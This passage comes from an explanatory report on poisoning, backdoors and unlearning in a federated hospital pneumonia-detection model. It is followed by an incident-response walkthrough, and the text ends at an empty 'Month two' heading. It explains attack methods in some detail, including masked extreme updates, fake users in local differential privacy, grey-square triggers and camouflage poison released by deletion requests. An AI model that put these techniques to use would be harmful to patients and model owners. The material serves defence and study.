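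The argument is more convincing as a description of how hospitals behave. Abtahi and colleagues say, without giving figures, that most hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they worry about breaking the rules. Pressure to keep less data could have a similar effect, for example if a hospital deletes its access logs before anyone suspects tampering. If a hospital removes every link between a scan and its patient, nobody can compare a suspicious label with the medical record. Hospitals could avoid this by replacing names with codes that only the patient's own hospital can reverse.

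### How secure aggregation hides a bad update

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the hospitals' updates, so the server can't check any one hospital's update for poisoning, even with legal permission. In one common method, each pair of hospitals shares a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel out in the total.

Suppose three hospitals each send a change to a single weight. Hospital A's change is 2, hospital B's is 3, and an attacker at hospital C sends 25. A and B share the number 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70.

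| Hospital | Real update | Shared numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50, +20 | 72 |
| B | 3 | −50, +70 | 23 |
| C (attacker) | 25 | −20, −70 | −65 |
| Total | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The shared numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct total of 30 and an average change of 10. It can't tell that C sent an extreme value, because three honest updates of 10 would have given the same total. Real systems draw the shared numbers from a huge range, which makes each masked update look random. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop participants from sending harmful updates.

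If the server had the real updates, it could detect that 25 is far from 2 and 3. It could then use robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the effect of outliers. The simplest method takes the median change to each weight, in this case 3 instead of the average of 10. Another method, Krum, selects the update closest to its neighbours. *SecureAFL* (2026) describes a system that shrinks any oversized update before taking the median. These methods all compare individual updates, which the server can't do if it has only the total.

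Robust aggregation doesn't always work even when nothing is hidden from the server. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, tested several methods on handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data, using six kinds of attack. Compared with training without an attack, taking the median lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points and Krum lowered it by 4.1. Krum had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers supplied the number of malicious participants. Three methods designed to identify and exclude attackers lowered accuracy by between 10 and 22 points on average because each failed badly against some attacks.

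These results measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the methods would stop a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact. Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers can also keep their updates within the normal range. An honest hospital with unusual patients, such as a children's hospital, may also look suspicious. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so it removes a useful but unreliable check.

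### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptography can restore part of this check. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system in which each participant proves that its hidden update is no larger than a set limit. The server leaves out any participant whose proof fails.

With a limit of 5, the attacker at hospital C could no longer send 25, but it could still send −5, which would cancel out the other two hospitals' updates. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest participants can still send false updates within the limit. Size limits work best against attackers who enlarge their updates to outweigh everyone else's, but cleverer attacks can get past them.

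The proofs also take time. On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, a participant needed about 1.1 seconds for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of roughly 16,000. The researchers designed Armadillo for small models, but a pneumonia detector might have 10 million weights. If the time kept growing in proportion to the size of the update, each hospital would need more than two and a half hours for every round of training.

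Most of the delay in Armadillo's tests came from waiting for participants to reply. With 1,000 simulated participants, a full round took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the closest earlier system, which needed more message exchanges. Armadillo relies on a committee of about 500 participants to help unlock the total, so it would need redesigning for 20 hospitals. Some earlier systems have no committee but must abandon a round if they detect cheating. Twenty hospitals that know one another could probably accept abandoned rounds more easily than a service running on thousands of phones.

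Robust aggregation on hidden updates takes more computation than checking their size. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a computer working on hidden numbers must follow the same steps whatever their values, because even stopping early could reveal something about them. Sorting updates or finding a median therefore takes a lot of computation. They built a simpler filter that excludes updates pointing in a different direction from the overall total, and it lost only 2.7 points of accuracy on average. However, their server still sees every update. Proofs let outsiders check that the server applied the filter honestly, but the team left hiding the updates from the server to later work.

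Testing only the combined model takes fewer resources. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), participants run the new model on their own data and report its loss. The server uses the results to adjust the reputations of the previous round's participants, then chooses the participants with the best reputations for the next round. This method is fully compatible with secure aggregation but, like other accuracy tests, would probably miss the grey-square backdoor.

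### Data that people randomise before sending

Some privacy protections also make an attack more powerful. Under local differential privacy, people's devices randomise their answers before sending them, so the organisation collecting the data can't be certain of anyone's true answer. Google has adopted the technique in Chrome, Apple in iOS and Microsoft in Windows 10, according to *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

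Suppose 10,000 patients use an app to report their main symptom from a list of ten. The app sends the true answer with probability *p* and each of the nine others with probability *q*, where

*p* = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 9) and *q* = 1 ÷ (e^ε + 9).

At an epsilon of 1, *p* is about 23% and *q* about 8.5%. To estimate how many patients really have chest pain, the organisation corrects for the randomising:

estimate = (number of "chest pain" reports − 10,000 × *q*) ÷ (*p* − *q*).

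Dividing by *p* − *q*, which is about 0.147, scales up false answers as well as honest ones. A fake user who skips the randomising and always sends "chest pain" raises the estimate by (1 − *q*) ÷ (*p* − *q*), or about 6.2 patients. If 500 patients really have chest pain, 100 such users would raise the estimate to about 1,124. If they lied about their symptom but let the app randomise the answer, they would add only about 100. Stricter privacy makes the problem worse. At an epsilon of 0.1, each fake user who skips the randomising adds about 87 patients to the estimate.

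*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the general reason. Privacy requires each person's message to depend very little on their real data, so the organisation has to treat small changes in the messages as signs of large changes in the data. The paper proves that some manipulation is unavoidable for several basic tasks if each person sends a single message and the results are reasonably accurate. The severity of the manipulation varies greatly between methods.

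Inspecting individual answers doesn't help much, because an honest user's answer may also be false. Defences that look for suspicious patterns across many answers do better, but Zhan and colleagues found that the latest ones gave too little protection against attackers who only wanted to change how items ranked. These attackers can concentrate their fake users on items that are already close together. The hospital model doesn't collect data this way, but a health service that gathered symptoms from patients' phones might.

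### How differential privacy limits poisoning

The hospitals' vendor would more likely use DP-SGD, which applies differential privacy during training. The vendor could still inspect every scan beforehand, so this protection wouldn't hide poisoned data from it. DP-SGD also limits the influence of each record, including poisoned ones.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) extends the limit from one record to *k* records by imagining that the attacker changes them one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a given result by at most e^ε, so *k* changes can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). With the small allowance *δ* included, the limit becomes

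probability with poison ≤ e^(*k*ε) × probability without it + *δ* × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1).

The table shows how quickly the multiplier e^(*k*ε) grows.

| Epsilon | 1 poisoned record | 10 poisoned records | 250 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 72 billion |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | A number with 109 digits |

Suppose that, without any poisoning, the randomness of training has a 0.1% chance of producing a detector that misses most pneumonia in patients over 80. With 250 poisoned scans and an epsilon of 0.01, the attacker could raise that chance to at most 1.2%, plus 0.1 percentage points if *δ* is one in a million. At an epsilon of 0.1, the formula gives a limit far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The vendor would need an epsilon below about 0.028 to guarantee anything about this outcome, but engineers commonly choose values above 1.

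Differential privacy can reduce the effect of poisoning even when its formal guarantee is useless, because the guarantee covers the worst possible attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which DP-SGD had this benefit. Poisoned records tended to change the weights more than clean ones did, and in different directions. DP-SGD's cap and noise counter both tendencies, but they may also reduce what the detector learns from patients with rare diseases.

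The vendor can also choose what counts as one record. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies the same formula to federated learning. If the vendor protected each hospital's whole contribution, one malicious hospital would count as a single record even if it supplied 250 false scans. At an epsilon of 1, it could multiply the probability of a bad result by at most 2.7, leaving *δ* aside. But hiding one hospital among 20 takes far more noise than hiding one scan among a million.

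### Guarantees without noise

Another approach calculates how far poisoning could change a model, without adding noise to its training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a range for each weight that covers every value the weight could reach if an attacker altered up to a chosen number of records. The ranges widen with each training step. If every combination of weights within the final ranges gives the same answer for a scan, no attack within the assumed limits could have changed that answer.

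The researchers tested this on retinal scans. They first trained a small network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out a rare condition called drusen. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch for the guaranteed accuracy to fall to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If the attacker could instead make slight changes to the images, altering about 500 scans was enough to push the guaranteed accuracy below that level.

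The guarantee was much weaker for backdoors, where the attacker can alter both the training data and the scan a doctor later submits. Even without poisoning, tiny changes to the submitted scans lowered guaranteed accuracy to below 50%. The medical test also covered only slight changes to pixels. A grey square changes a few pixels a lot, so these results would not rule out the hospital model's backdoor.

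Calculating the ranges usually increases the running time by less than a factor of two. The guarantees hold only if the attacker can't influence the order of the training data, the starting weights or the training settings. They also become weaker as networks grow, because the method uses the worst case for each weight separately, even when no single attack could cause all of those worst cases together. The method might therefore give no useful guarantee for a large pneumonia detector with every layer trained.

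The same ranges can also improve privacy. An operator can protect training records by adding noise to a model's answers, normally enough for the most sensitive answer possible. An answer needs less noise if the ranges show that it would stay the same even after several records changed. In three tests, including one on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues kept accuracy close to that of a noise-free model at epsilons up to ten times smaller than the usual method needed. The gains were greatest in the two non-medical tests.

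## Can a poisoned or leaking model be repaired?

Even a careful vendor may release a model before discovering that it was poisoned or has memorised a patient's record. The vendor can then return to an earlier version, retrain without the suspect data, use machine unlearning to adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights alone and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

| Remedy | Does it remove a planted behaviour? | Does it remove a memorised record? | Main cost |
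|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Yes, if the version predates the poison | Yes, if the version predates the record | Everything the model has learned since |
| Retraining from a clean starting point | Yes, if the vendor has found nearly all the poison | Yes | A full training run |
| Approximate unlearning | Unreliably | Sometimes, though it may only hide the record | Up to a tenth of a training run in the main tests, and often some accuracy |
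| Filters | No, but they may block a known trigger | No, but they may block the output | False alarms and misses |

None of these remedies changes a copy of the weights that a thief already has.

### Going back or starting again

Returning to an earlier version is the fastest repair, if the vendor saved one. It is hard to know how far back to go. If an intruder has added 20 false scans a month for 14 months, the last clean version of the hospital model is more than a year old. A record that the model memorised may have entered the training data even earlier. The vendor must also remove the false scans from the data store, or the next training run will poison the model again.

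Retraining works only from a clean starting point. If the vendor begins each month's training from the previous month's weights, a planted behaviour may carry over. If someone tampered with the base model, the vendor would also need a different base model.

### Splitting the data to make retraining cheaper

Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee as retraining the model without the deleted record, but repeats only part of the training. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) split the training data into groups called shards, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' answers by vote. Each record belongs to one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that shard's model.

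Suppose that a full training run on the hospital model's one million scans takes 200 hours, and that training time is proportional to the number of scans. With 20 shards of 50,000 scans, retraining one shard takes 10 hours. If the vendor deletes *K* randomly placed scans in one batch, the average number of shards it must retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^*K*),

because each scan has a 95% chance of being outside any given shard.

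| Scans to delete | Shards to retrain, on average | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 19 | 191 |
| 250 | 20 | 200 |

Sharding therefore works much better for occasional erasure requests than for removing poisoned data scattered across the whole dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that sharding stops saving retraining time at about three deletions per shard.

The vendor can save more time by dividing each shard into slices. It adds one slice at a time during training and saves the weights before each addition. To delete a scan, it returns to the weights saved just before that scan's slice was added and retrains from there. With ten slices per shard, this takes 10 hours if the scan is in the first slice, 1.8 hours if it is in the last and 7 hours on average. But the vendor must store about 200 sets of weights, all of which a thief could copy.

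Each model also learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 18 deletions from a collection of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points. This is encouraging for the hospital model, which also starts from a base model.

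The vendor could also give each hospital its own shard. An intruder who broke into one hospital's upload system would corrupt one of the 20 models, and the other 19 would outvote it. Bourtoule and colleagues did not design their method to counter poisoning. Giving each hospital a shard wouldn't stop someone with the vendor's storage key from poisoning all of them, and a model trained on one hospital's patients might do worse on another's.

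### Approximate unlearning leaves poison behind

Approximate unlearning takes less compute because it changes the finished model directly. The simplest method continues training on the clean data, in the hope that the model will forget the unwanted records. Gradient ascent instead updates the model to increase its loss on those records.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned record and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. No method matched full retraining across the different kinds of poison.

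One attack aimed to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. The table gives the results with 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the training data.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to agree with the old model on clean data and disagree on poison | 84.2% |
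| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10%, the same as guessing |

Further training on clean data almost repaired this damage. But it usually failed against poison that targeted particular images, even though the model's overall accuracy stayed high. The hospitals' vendor could therefore see accuracy return to normal while the grey-square backdoor still worked.

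Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned records move the weights further than the same number of ordinary records do, so undoing their effect takes more training. Poisoned records also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, since ordinary chest X-rays, for example, contain no grey square.

An ordinary privacy audit could easily miss the failure. Most of the eight methods looked successful in a simple membership inference test, so the researchers devised a stricter one. They added faint random noise to some training pictures, kept a copy of the noise and then tried to make the model unlearn those pictures. For each picture they calculated

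score = (*g* · *ξ*) ÷ (*σ*‖*g*‖),

where *ξ* is the noise, *σ* is its standard deviation and *g* shows how the model's loss on the original picture changes with each pixel. The scores average about zero if the model retains no trace of the noise. In one test the average, ignoring its sign, was 0.35 before unlearning and still 0.23 afterwards. A vendor could mark some of its own scans like this to check an unlearning method, and would need only one training run to do so.

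Backdoors are hard to remove even when the defender knows how to activate them. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers searched for alternative patterns that activate a planted backdoor, then fine-tuned the model on correctly labeled images containing these patterns. After this repair, the patterns still activated three kinds of backdoor more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10. For a fourth kind, the repair worked on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), gradient ascent can fail in a different way, by redirecting a trigger to another wrong answer instead of disabling it.

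### When investigators find only some of the poison

An investigator has to find the poisoned records before removing them, whereas a patient's erasure request specifies which record to remove. If the vendor inspected a random tenth of its scans, the sample would include only about 25 of 250 poisoned ones.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested whether retraining removes a backdoor when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. They put a small white mark on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training data, and gave them all the same label. They then removed the poisoned images they treated as identified and retrained the model from scratch. The backdoor was as strong as before unless they had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images, so little more than 100 remaining images could sustain it. A vendor could therefore pay for retraining,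 the most expensive remedy in the table, and still get a model with the backdoor.

Another method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), needed far less information. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the other data. SSD removed the backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison, but accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images fell by an average of 9 percentage points. It did nothing against a second attack, in which the researchers swapped the labels on half the cat and dog images. They found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, whereas the effect of the swapped labels was more spread out. An attacker who relabelled elderly patients' pneumonia scans as healthy might therefore do damage that SSD can't repair.

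Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on scans of lymph node tissue, which a model had to classify as cancerous or not. Retraining again worked poorly until they had identified most of the poison, while SSD again worked when they had identified only a little. SCRUB also did well this time, because in a task with only two answers, pushing the model away from the wrong answer pushes it towards the right one. The pneumonia detector also has two answers, so SCRUB may be worth trying on it, though Pawelczyk and colleagues' results are a reason to test the repaired model carefully.

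Newer methods have improved on SSD. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports a method that removed 93.7% of the poison's effect when only part of the poison had been identified, compared with 40.7% for full retraining. The method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for SSD. For models trained on network data, such as social connections, *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that repaired most of the damage when only 5% of the altered data had been identified.

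These methods aim to restore correct answers, while privacy unlearning aims to produce a model that could have come from training without the record, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that poison works by changing a model's behaviour, so a model that can't reproduce any of the poisoned records may still misbehave.

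### Can attackers recover forgotten records?

Researchers now test privacy unlearning by trying to reverse it, for example by compressing the model. Companies often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values, to make a model cheaper to run. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, compression could round both values to 0.5, which would erase the change. A company could therefore reverse unlearning by accident. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who compresses stolen weights to recover forgotten information, and reports that 4-bit compression restored much of it in one test.

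An attacker can also train the model again. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret came back after one to three steps of training on the secret itself. Anyone who can do this already knows the secret, so the attack isn't much use. But the recovery suggests that the edit had hidden the information rather than removed it. A tool that reads the model's internal activity could also still detect the secret perfectly.

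A more realistic attacker knows some of the deleted material and wants the rest. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the most encouraging result against this attack. The researchers made a model forget facts about five topics, retrained it on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. Compressing the model to 4 bits recovered none of the forgotten facts. A rival method designed to resist retraining failed a milder test, in which the model's accuracy on questions about the forgotten material rose to 58% after training on other material.

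These tests need controls, because retraining or compression can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts a forgotten fact as recovered only if answers to comparable control questions haven't changed by a similar amount. It also keeps the material used for retraining separate from the test questions.

Even a model that passes a test of forgetting may differ from one that never saw the record. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), slightly altered copies of forgotten records can reveal the difference. Deletion can also leak information through the comparisons between model versions described earlier. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) provides a standard set of tests for such leaks.

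### Filters

A filter is quick to install and has little effect on the model's accuracy in other cases. A chatbot's operator could block any answer that contains a particular patient's name. The hospitals' vendor could reject scans with a grey square in the corner, if it knew about the square. But anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

*GDPR & AI*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends safeguards at this stage because removing data's influence from a trained model "remains an unsolved computer science research problem". The paper argues for lighter duties on AI developers, so it is not neutral, but Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments support its technical point for large models. The paper also acknowledges that all filters make mistakes, and gives the example of one meant to remove an identifier from training data that also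 removed coordinates the model needed to learn geometry.

### Deletion requests that release hidden poison

The option to delete records also gives attackers a new way to poison a model. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who adds two sets of records to the training data, one containing poison and the other containing "camouflage" that cancels it. The model behaves normally until the owner deletes the camouflage at the attacker's request, and the poison then takes effect.

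In a simple model that chooses between two answers, the attacker can add each poisoned scan twice with opposite labels. The two copies push the weights equally in opposite directions, so deleting one copy leaves the other's push unopposed. The owner could catch this version of the attack by looking for identical scans with conflicting labels.

Di and colleagues' main version is harder to catch. It makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images so that training on the poison images makes the model misclassify one particular picture, and training on the camouflage images corrects the mistake. On CIFAR-10, they used 300 poison images and 300 camouflage images among 50,000. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four network designs and about 30% of the time in two others. An attacker can also test attempts privately and use one that succeeds. If one attempt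 in five works, ten attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Careful unlearning doesn't prevent this attack. The researchers honoured the deletion request by retraining from scratch, the most thorough method available, and the deletion itself activated the poison. The attacker needed to know a good deal, including the model's design and how it responded to new images, although the attack sometimes worked on other designs. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a version that plants a backdoor without any access to the owner's model.

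Deletion requests can cause other kinds of harm:

- A rapid series of requests can wear down a model's general abilities if the owner uses approximate unlearning, as *FIT to Forget* warns.
- Specially made records can force the owner into full retraining each time someone asks to delete them, an attack described in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024).
- An attacker can use a backdoor and then have it unlearned, which removes the evidence. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) is about this tactic.

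Screening the data offers limited protection. Checks for unusual clusters of records failed to detect Di and colleagues' images. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) reports that standard poison detectors also missed the ordinary-looking records used in another malicious deletion attack.

Unlike a website that accepts data from anyone, the hospitals can confirm that a request comes from a real patient. The GDPR normally gives them a month to respond, which leaves time to investigate. If a suspicious group of requests involves scans uploaded by one account, the vendor could also leave that account's other scans out of training, since any poison is probably among them. Before release, the vendor could run the old and new versions on the same recent scans and ask a radiologist to review any large changes, though this might miss an attack on a single patient's scan. To guard against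 vanishing backdoors, the vendor should keep a secure copy of each released version for investigators, although that copy may contain data that a patient wants erased.

### What the law can require

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand the erasure of their data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent an organisation relied on. Exceptions include legal duties to keep records. A hospital might therefore have to keep a scan in a patient's medical file but remove it from the training pool. Whether it must also change the detector depends on whether the weights contain that patient's personal data, and European authorities disagree on that question.

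*GDPR & AI* argues, citing France's data protection authority, that erasing one person's data from a model is often impossible without complete retraining. This is a fair description of a large language model trained on much of the web, but it is less convincing for the hospital model, which the vendor retrains every month anyway. The vendor could delete the scan from the pool and build the next release from a clean base model.

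Data protection authorities can order more drastic remedies. Article 58 of the GDPR allows them to order the erasure of data or ban its use. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority may order the developer to erase that data. If that isn't possible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate.

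The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models. Di and colleagues cite its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which required the photo storage company to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC imposed similar terms on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition. Destroying a model also removes any backdoor in it, but these orders addressed misuse of personal data, not tampering.

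In a March 2025 complaint, the privacy group noyb asked for a less drastic remedy after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his sons. It asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, and argued that hiding false information from users isn't enough. The unlearning experiments support noyb's doubts about filters, but they also suggest that an authority that orders fine-tuning should ask for proof that it worked.

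Erasure law would not help with a backdoor made from 250 computer-generated scans, because no patient can ask for their removal. The hospitals would have to rely on their security duties and on medical device rules, which let regulators require a manufacturer to correct or withdraw an unsafe product.

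## How should an organisation respond when data may be both stolen and altered?

Before a vendor can repair a model, it has to find out what the intruder did, which can take weeks. Meanwhile, the hospitals must decide whether clinicians can keep using the model, whom to tell and what evidence to keep.

Suppose that on 1 March someone steals a storage key that allows its holder to read and overwrite both the hospital model's scans and its weights. The monthly retraining runs on 5 March, and the new version goes live on 7 March. The 20 hospitals together send in about 1,000 scans a day, so the new version has scored about 3,000 by the time the vendor calls them at 9 a.m. on 10 March.

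| Time | What did the intruder read? | What did the intruder change? | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Replace keys, freeze retraining, copy everything, return to the February version |
| Hour 24 | Up to 400,000 scans; probably the weights | 12,000 labels | Recheck the 3,000 recent results |
| Hour 72 | No new facts | 33,000 new scans still unchecked | Notify the authority; publish a notice |
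| Week two | Scans from eight hospitals | 250 invented scans as well | Write to patients; retrain |
| Month two | Whether the weights were copied is still uncertain | Every record accounted for | Release a new version; delete most of the evidence |

### Hour 0

The vendor first replaces both of the account's access keys. It also replaces any passwords and keys in files the intruder could read, because the intruder at Cursor used credentials found in stolen training records to get into other systems. It then suspends retraining, new releases and the automatic deletion of logs and old files. Hospitals can keep uploading scans, which the vendor stores separately from the suspect data.

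Next, the vendor replaces the stolen key and then copies the scans, labels, logs and every saved version of the weights, before anyone starts cleaning up. Replacing the key first is safe because it doesn't change any scans or weights. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack. That order is wrong for a stolen key, because the intruder could keep altering scans while the vendor copied them. At 10 megabytes per scan, one million scans take up 10 terabytes, which would take about 22 hours to copy at one gigabit per second. After replacing the key, the vendor can take a snapshot, a frozen view of the store that cloud services can usually create quickly, and copy from that into a separate account.

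The hospitals also have to decide whether clinicians should keep using the March version. Nobody has found anything wrong with it, but it was trained on data the intruder could have altered. The February version predates the theft, and returning to it would lose only a month of learning. However, the intruder could also have overwritten the saved February weights. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to security incidents, recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. The vendor can do this by comparing the file's hash, or checksum, with one it recorded outside the account.

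If the hashes match, the hospitals switch to the February version. If the vendor has no outside record, the hospitals should turn the detector off and have radiologists read every scan without it. This could also harm patients, because likely pneumonia cases will wait longer if the detector normally moves them to the front of the queue. Weighing slower readings against missed cases is a clinical judgement, so a clinical safety lead should make the decision. In CoSAI's example table of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work and lawyers advise, so a hospital would need to add a clinician.

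The hospitals should treat the vendor's call as the start of the 72 hours they have to notify the data protection authority, even if they could argue that the period began later.

### Hour 24

The account's logs recorded every change but not individual reads, which some cloud services log only if the customer turns on that setting. Network records show that about 4 terabytes more data than usual left the account after the theft. That is enough for 400,000 scans, but the records don't show which ones. They also can't show whether the weights were taken. A detector with 10 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, the same as four scans, which is too little to notice in the total. The hospitals should therefore assume that the intruder has a copy of the weights.

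To find out what changed, the vendor computes a hash of every scan and compares the hashes with a list it made for the February training run and stored elsewhere. At 500 megabytes per second, this takes less than six hours. All one million scans on the list match. Another 33,000 scans arrived after the vendor made the list, so they have no trusted hashes yet.

Labels are harder to check because clinicians are allowed to correct them. The vendor compares the current labels with the February ones and finds 12,400 differences. Clinicians' logged corrections explain 400 of them. The other 12,000 all changed "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" in patients over 80, affecting about 60% of the pneumonia scans in that age group.

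The live March weights match the hash that the training job recorded, so nobody swapped the file after training. But the model may still be unsound, because the training job used the altered labels.

The priority now is the patients whose scans the March version has already scored. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, recommends reassessing everything a compromised outside model produced. The vendor runs the February version on the same 3,000 scans. It flags 60 of the 150 scans from patients over 80 as likely pneumonia, whereas the March version flagged 30.

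Radiologists reread every scan on which the two versions disagree, and the hospitals call back any patient whose pneumonia was missed. Neither should wait for lawyers to classify the incident. Comparing the versions should also show whether anyone has used a hidden trigger, because the clean February version would score a scan with the trigger normally.

### Hour 72

The vendor has also compared the two versions on older scans, taken from a copy made before the theft in case the intruder tampered with the test set. One measure that OWASP suggests for this is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares how often two versions give each kind of result:

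PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

The March version flags 19% of all the test scans, compared with 20% for the February version. The PSI is therefore

(0.19 − 0.20) × ln(0.19 ÷ 0.20) + (0.81 − 0.80) × ln(0.81 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0006.

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, so the March version would easily pass. But among patients over 80, who make up 5% of the scans, the share flagged fell from 40% to 20%, which gives a PSI of 0.20. The vendor therefore needs to test each group of patients separately, though these tests would still miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the test scans.

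OWASP also lists tools that look for backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for small patterns that change a model's answer, while STRIP disturbs a scan and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. A positive result would be useful, but a negative one wouldn't justify putting the March version back into use.

The hospitals now have to notify the authority without knowing whose scans the intruder copied. The GDPR allows approximate numbers, so the hospitals can report that up to 400,000 scans were probably copied from the account, that they are treating the weights as stolen, and that someone changed 12,000 labels. They should also report that nobody has checked the newest 33,000 scans.

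Patients are harder to notify. If the scans came from about 500,000 people, writing to all of them would alarm many whose scans the intruder never copied, but identifying the people affected could take weeks. The GDPR allows a public notice when individual letters would take disproportionate effort, so the hospitals could publish one now and send letters once they know more. The notice should separate the possible theft of scans from the risk of a missed diagnosis, because a patient who had an X-ray between 7 and 10 March may need medical attention.

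### Week two

Each hospital computes hashes of its original scans, and the vendor compares them with hashes of the 33,000 newest scans in the pool. The vendor finds 250 scans that no hospital has a record of. All 250 have a small grey square in the corner and the label "no pneumonia", so the March version probably contains a backdoor, in addition to performing poorly on older patients.

If the vendor had corrected the 12,000 labels on the second day and retrained immediately, it would have built the backdoor into a version it believed to be clean. The vendor should therefore keep retraining frozen until it has accounted for every record, even if it has found one convincing explanation for the detector's errors. Nelson and colleagues warn that investigators who search only superficially can underestimate an incident and allow it to continue elsewhere.

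Tight deadlines can make this advice harder to follow. For a critical incident, OWASP gives example targets of 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The hospitals could have met the containment and restoration targets by replacing the keys and returning to the February version. But a team under pressure to remove the cause within four hours would have been tempted to retrain too early.

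Investigators also check whether the intruder had access before 1 March. If the intruder had altered data before the February training run, both the February version and the list of trusted hashes would be suspect. The investigators find no earlier access.

More detailed network records show that the intruder downloaded the folders of eight hospitals, containing about 400,000 scans of 200,000 patients. The hospitals send the authority an update and write to those patients. They also correct the public notice so that patients of the other 12 hospitals know the investigation found no copying of their scans. Patients whose labels the intruder altered will want to know whether their medical records are still correct. The stolen key opened only the vendor's store, but the hospitals should compare the medical records with the altered labels before reassuring anyone.

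### Month two

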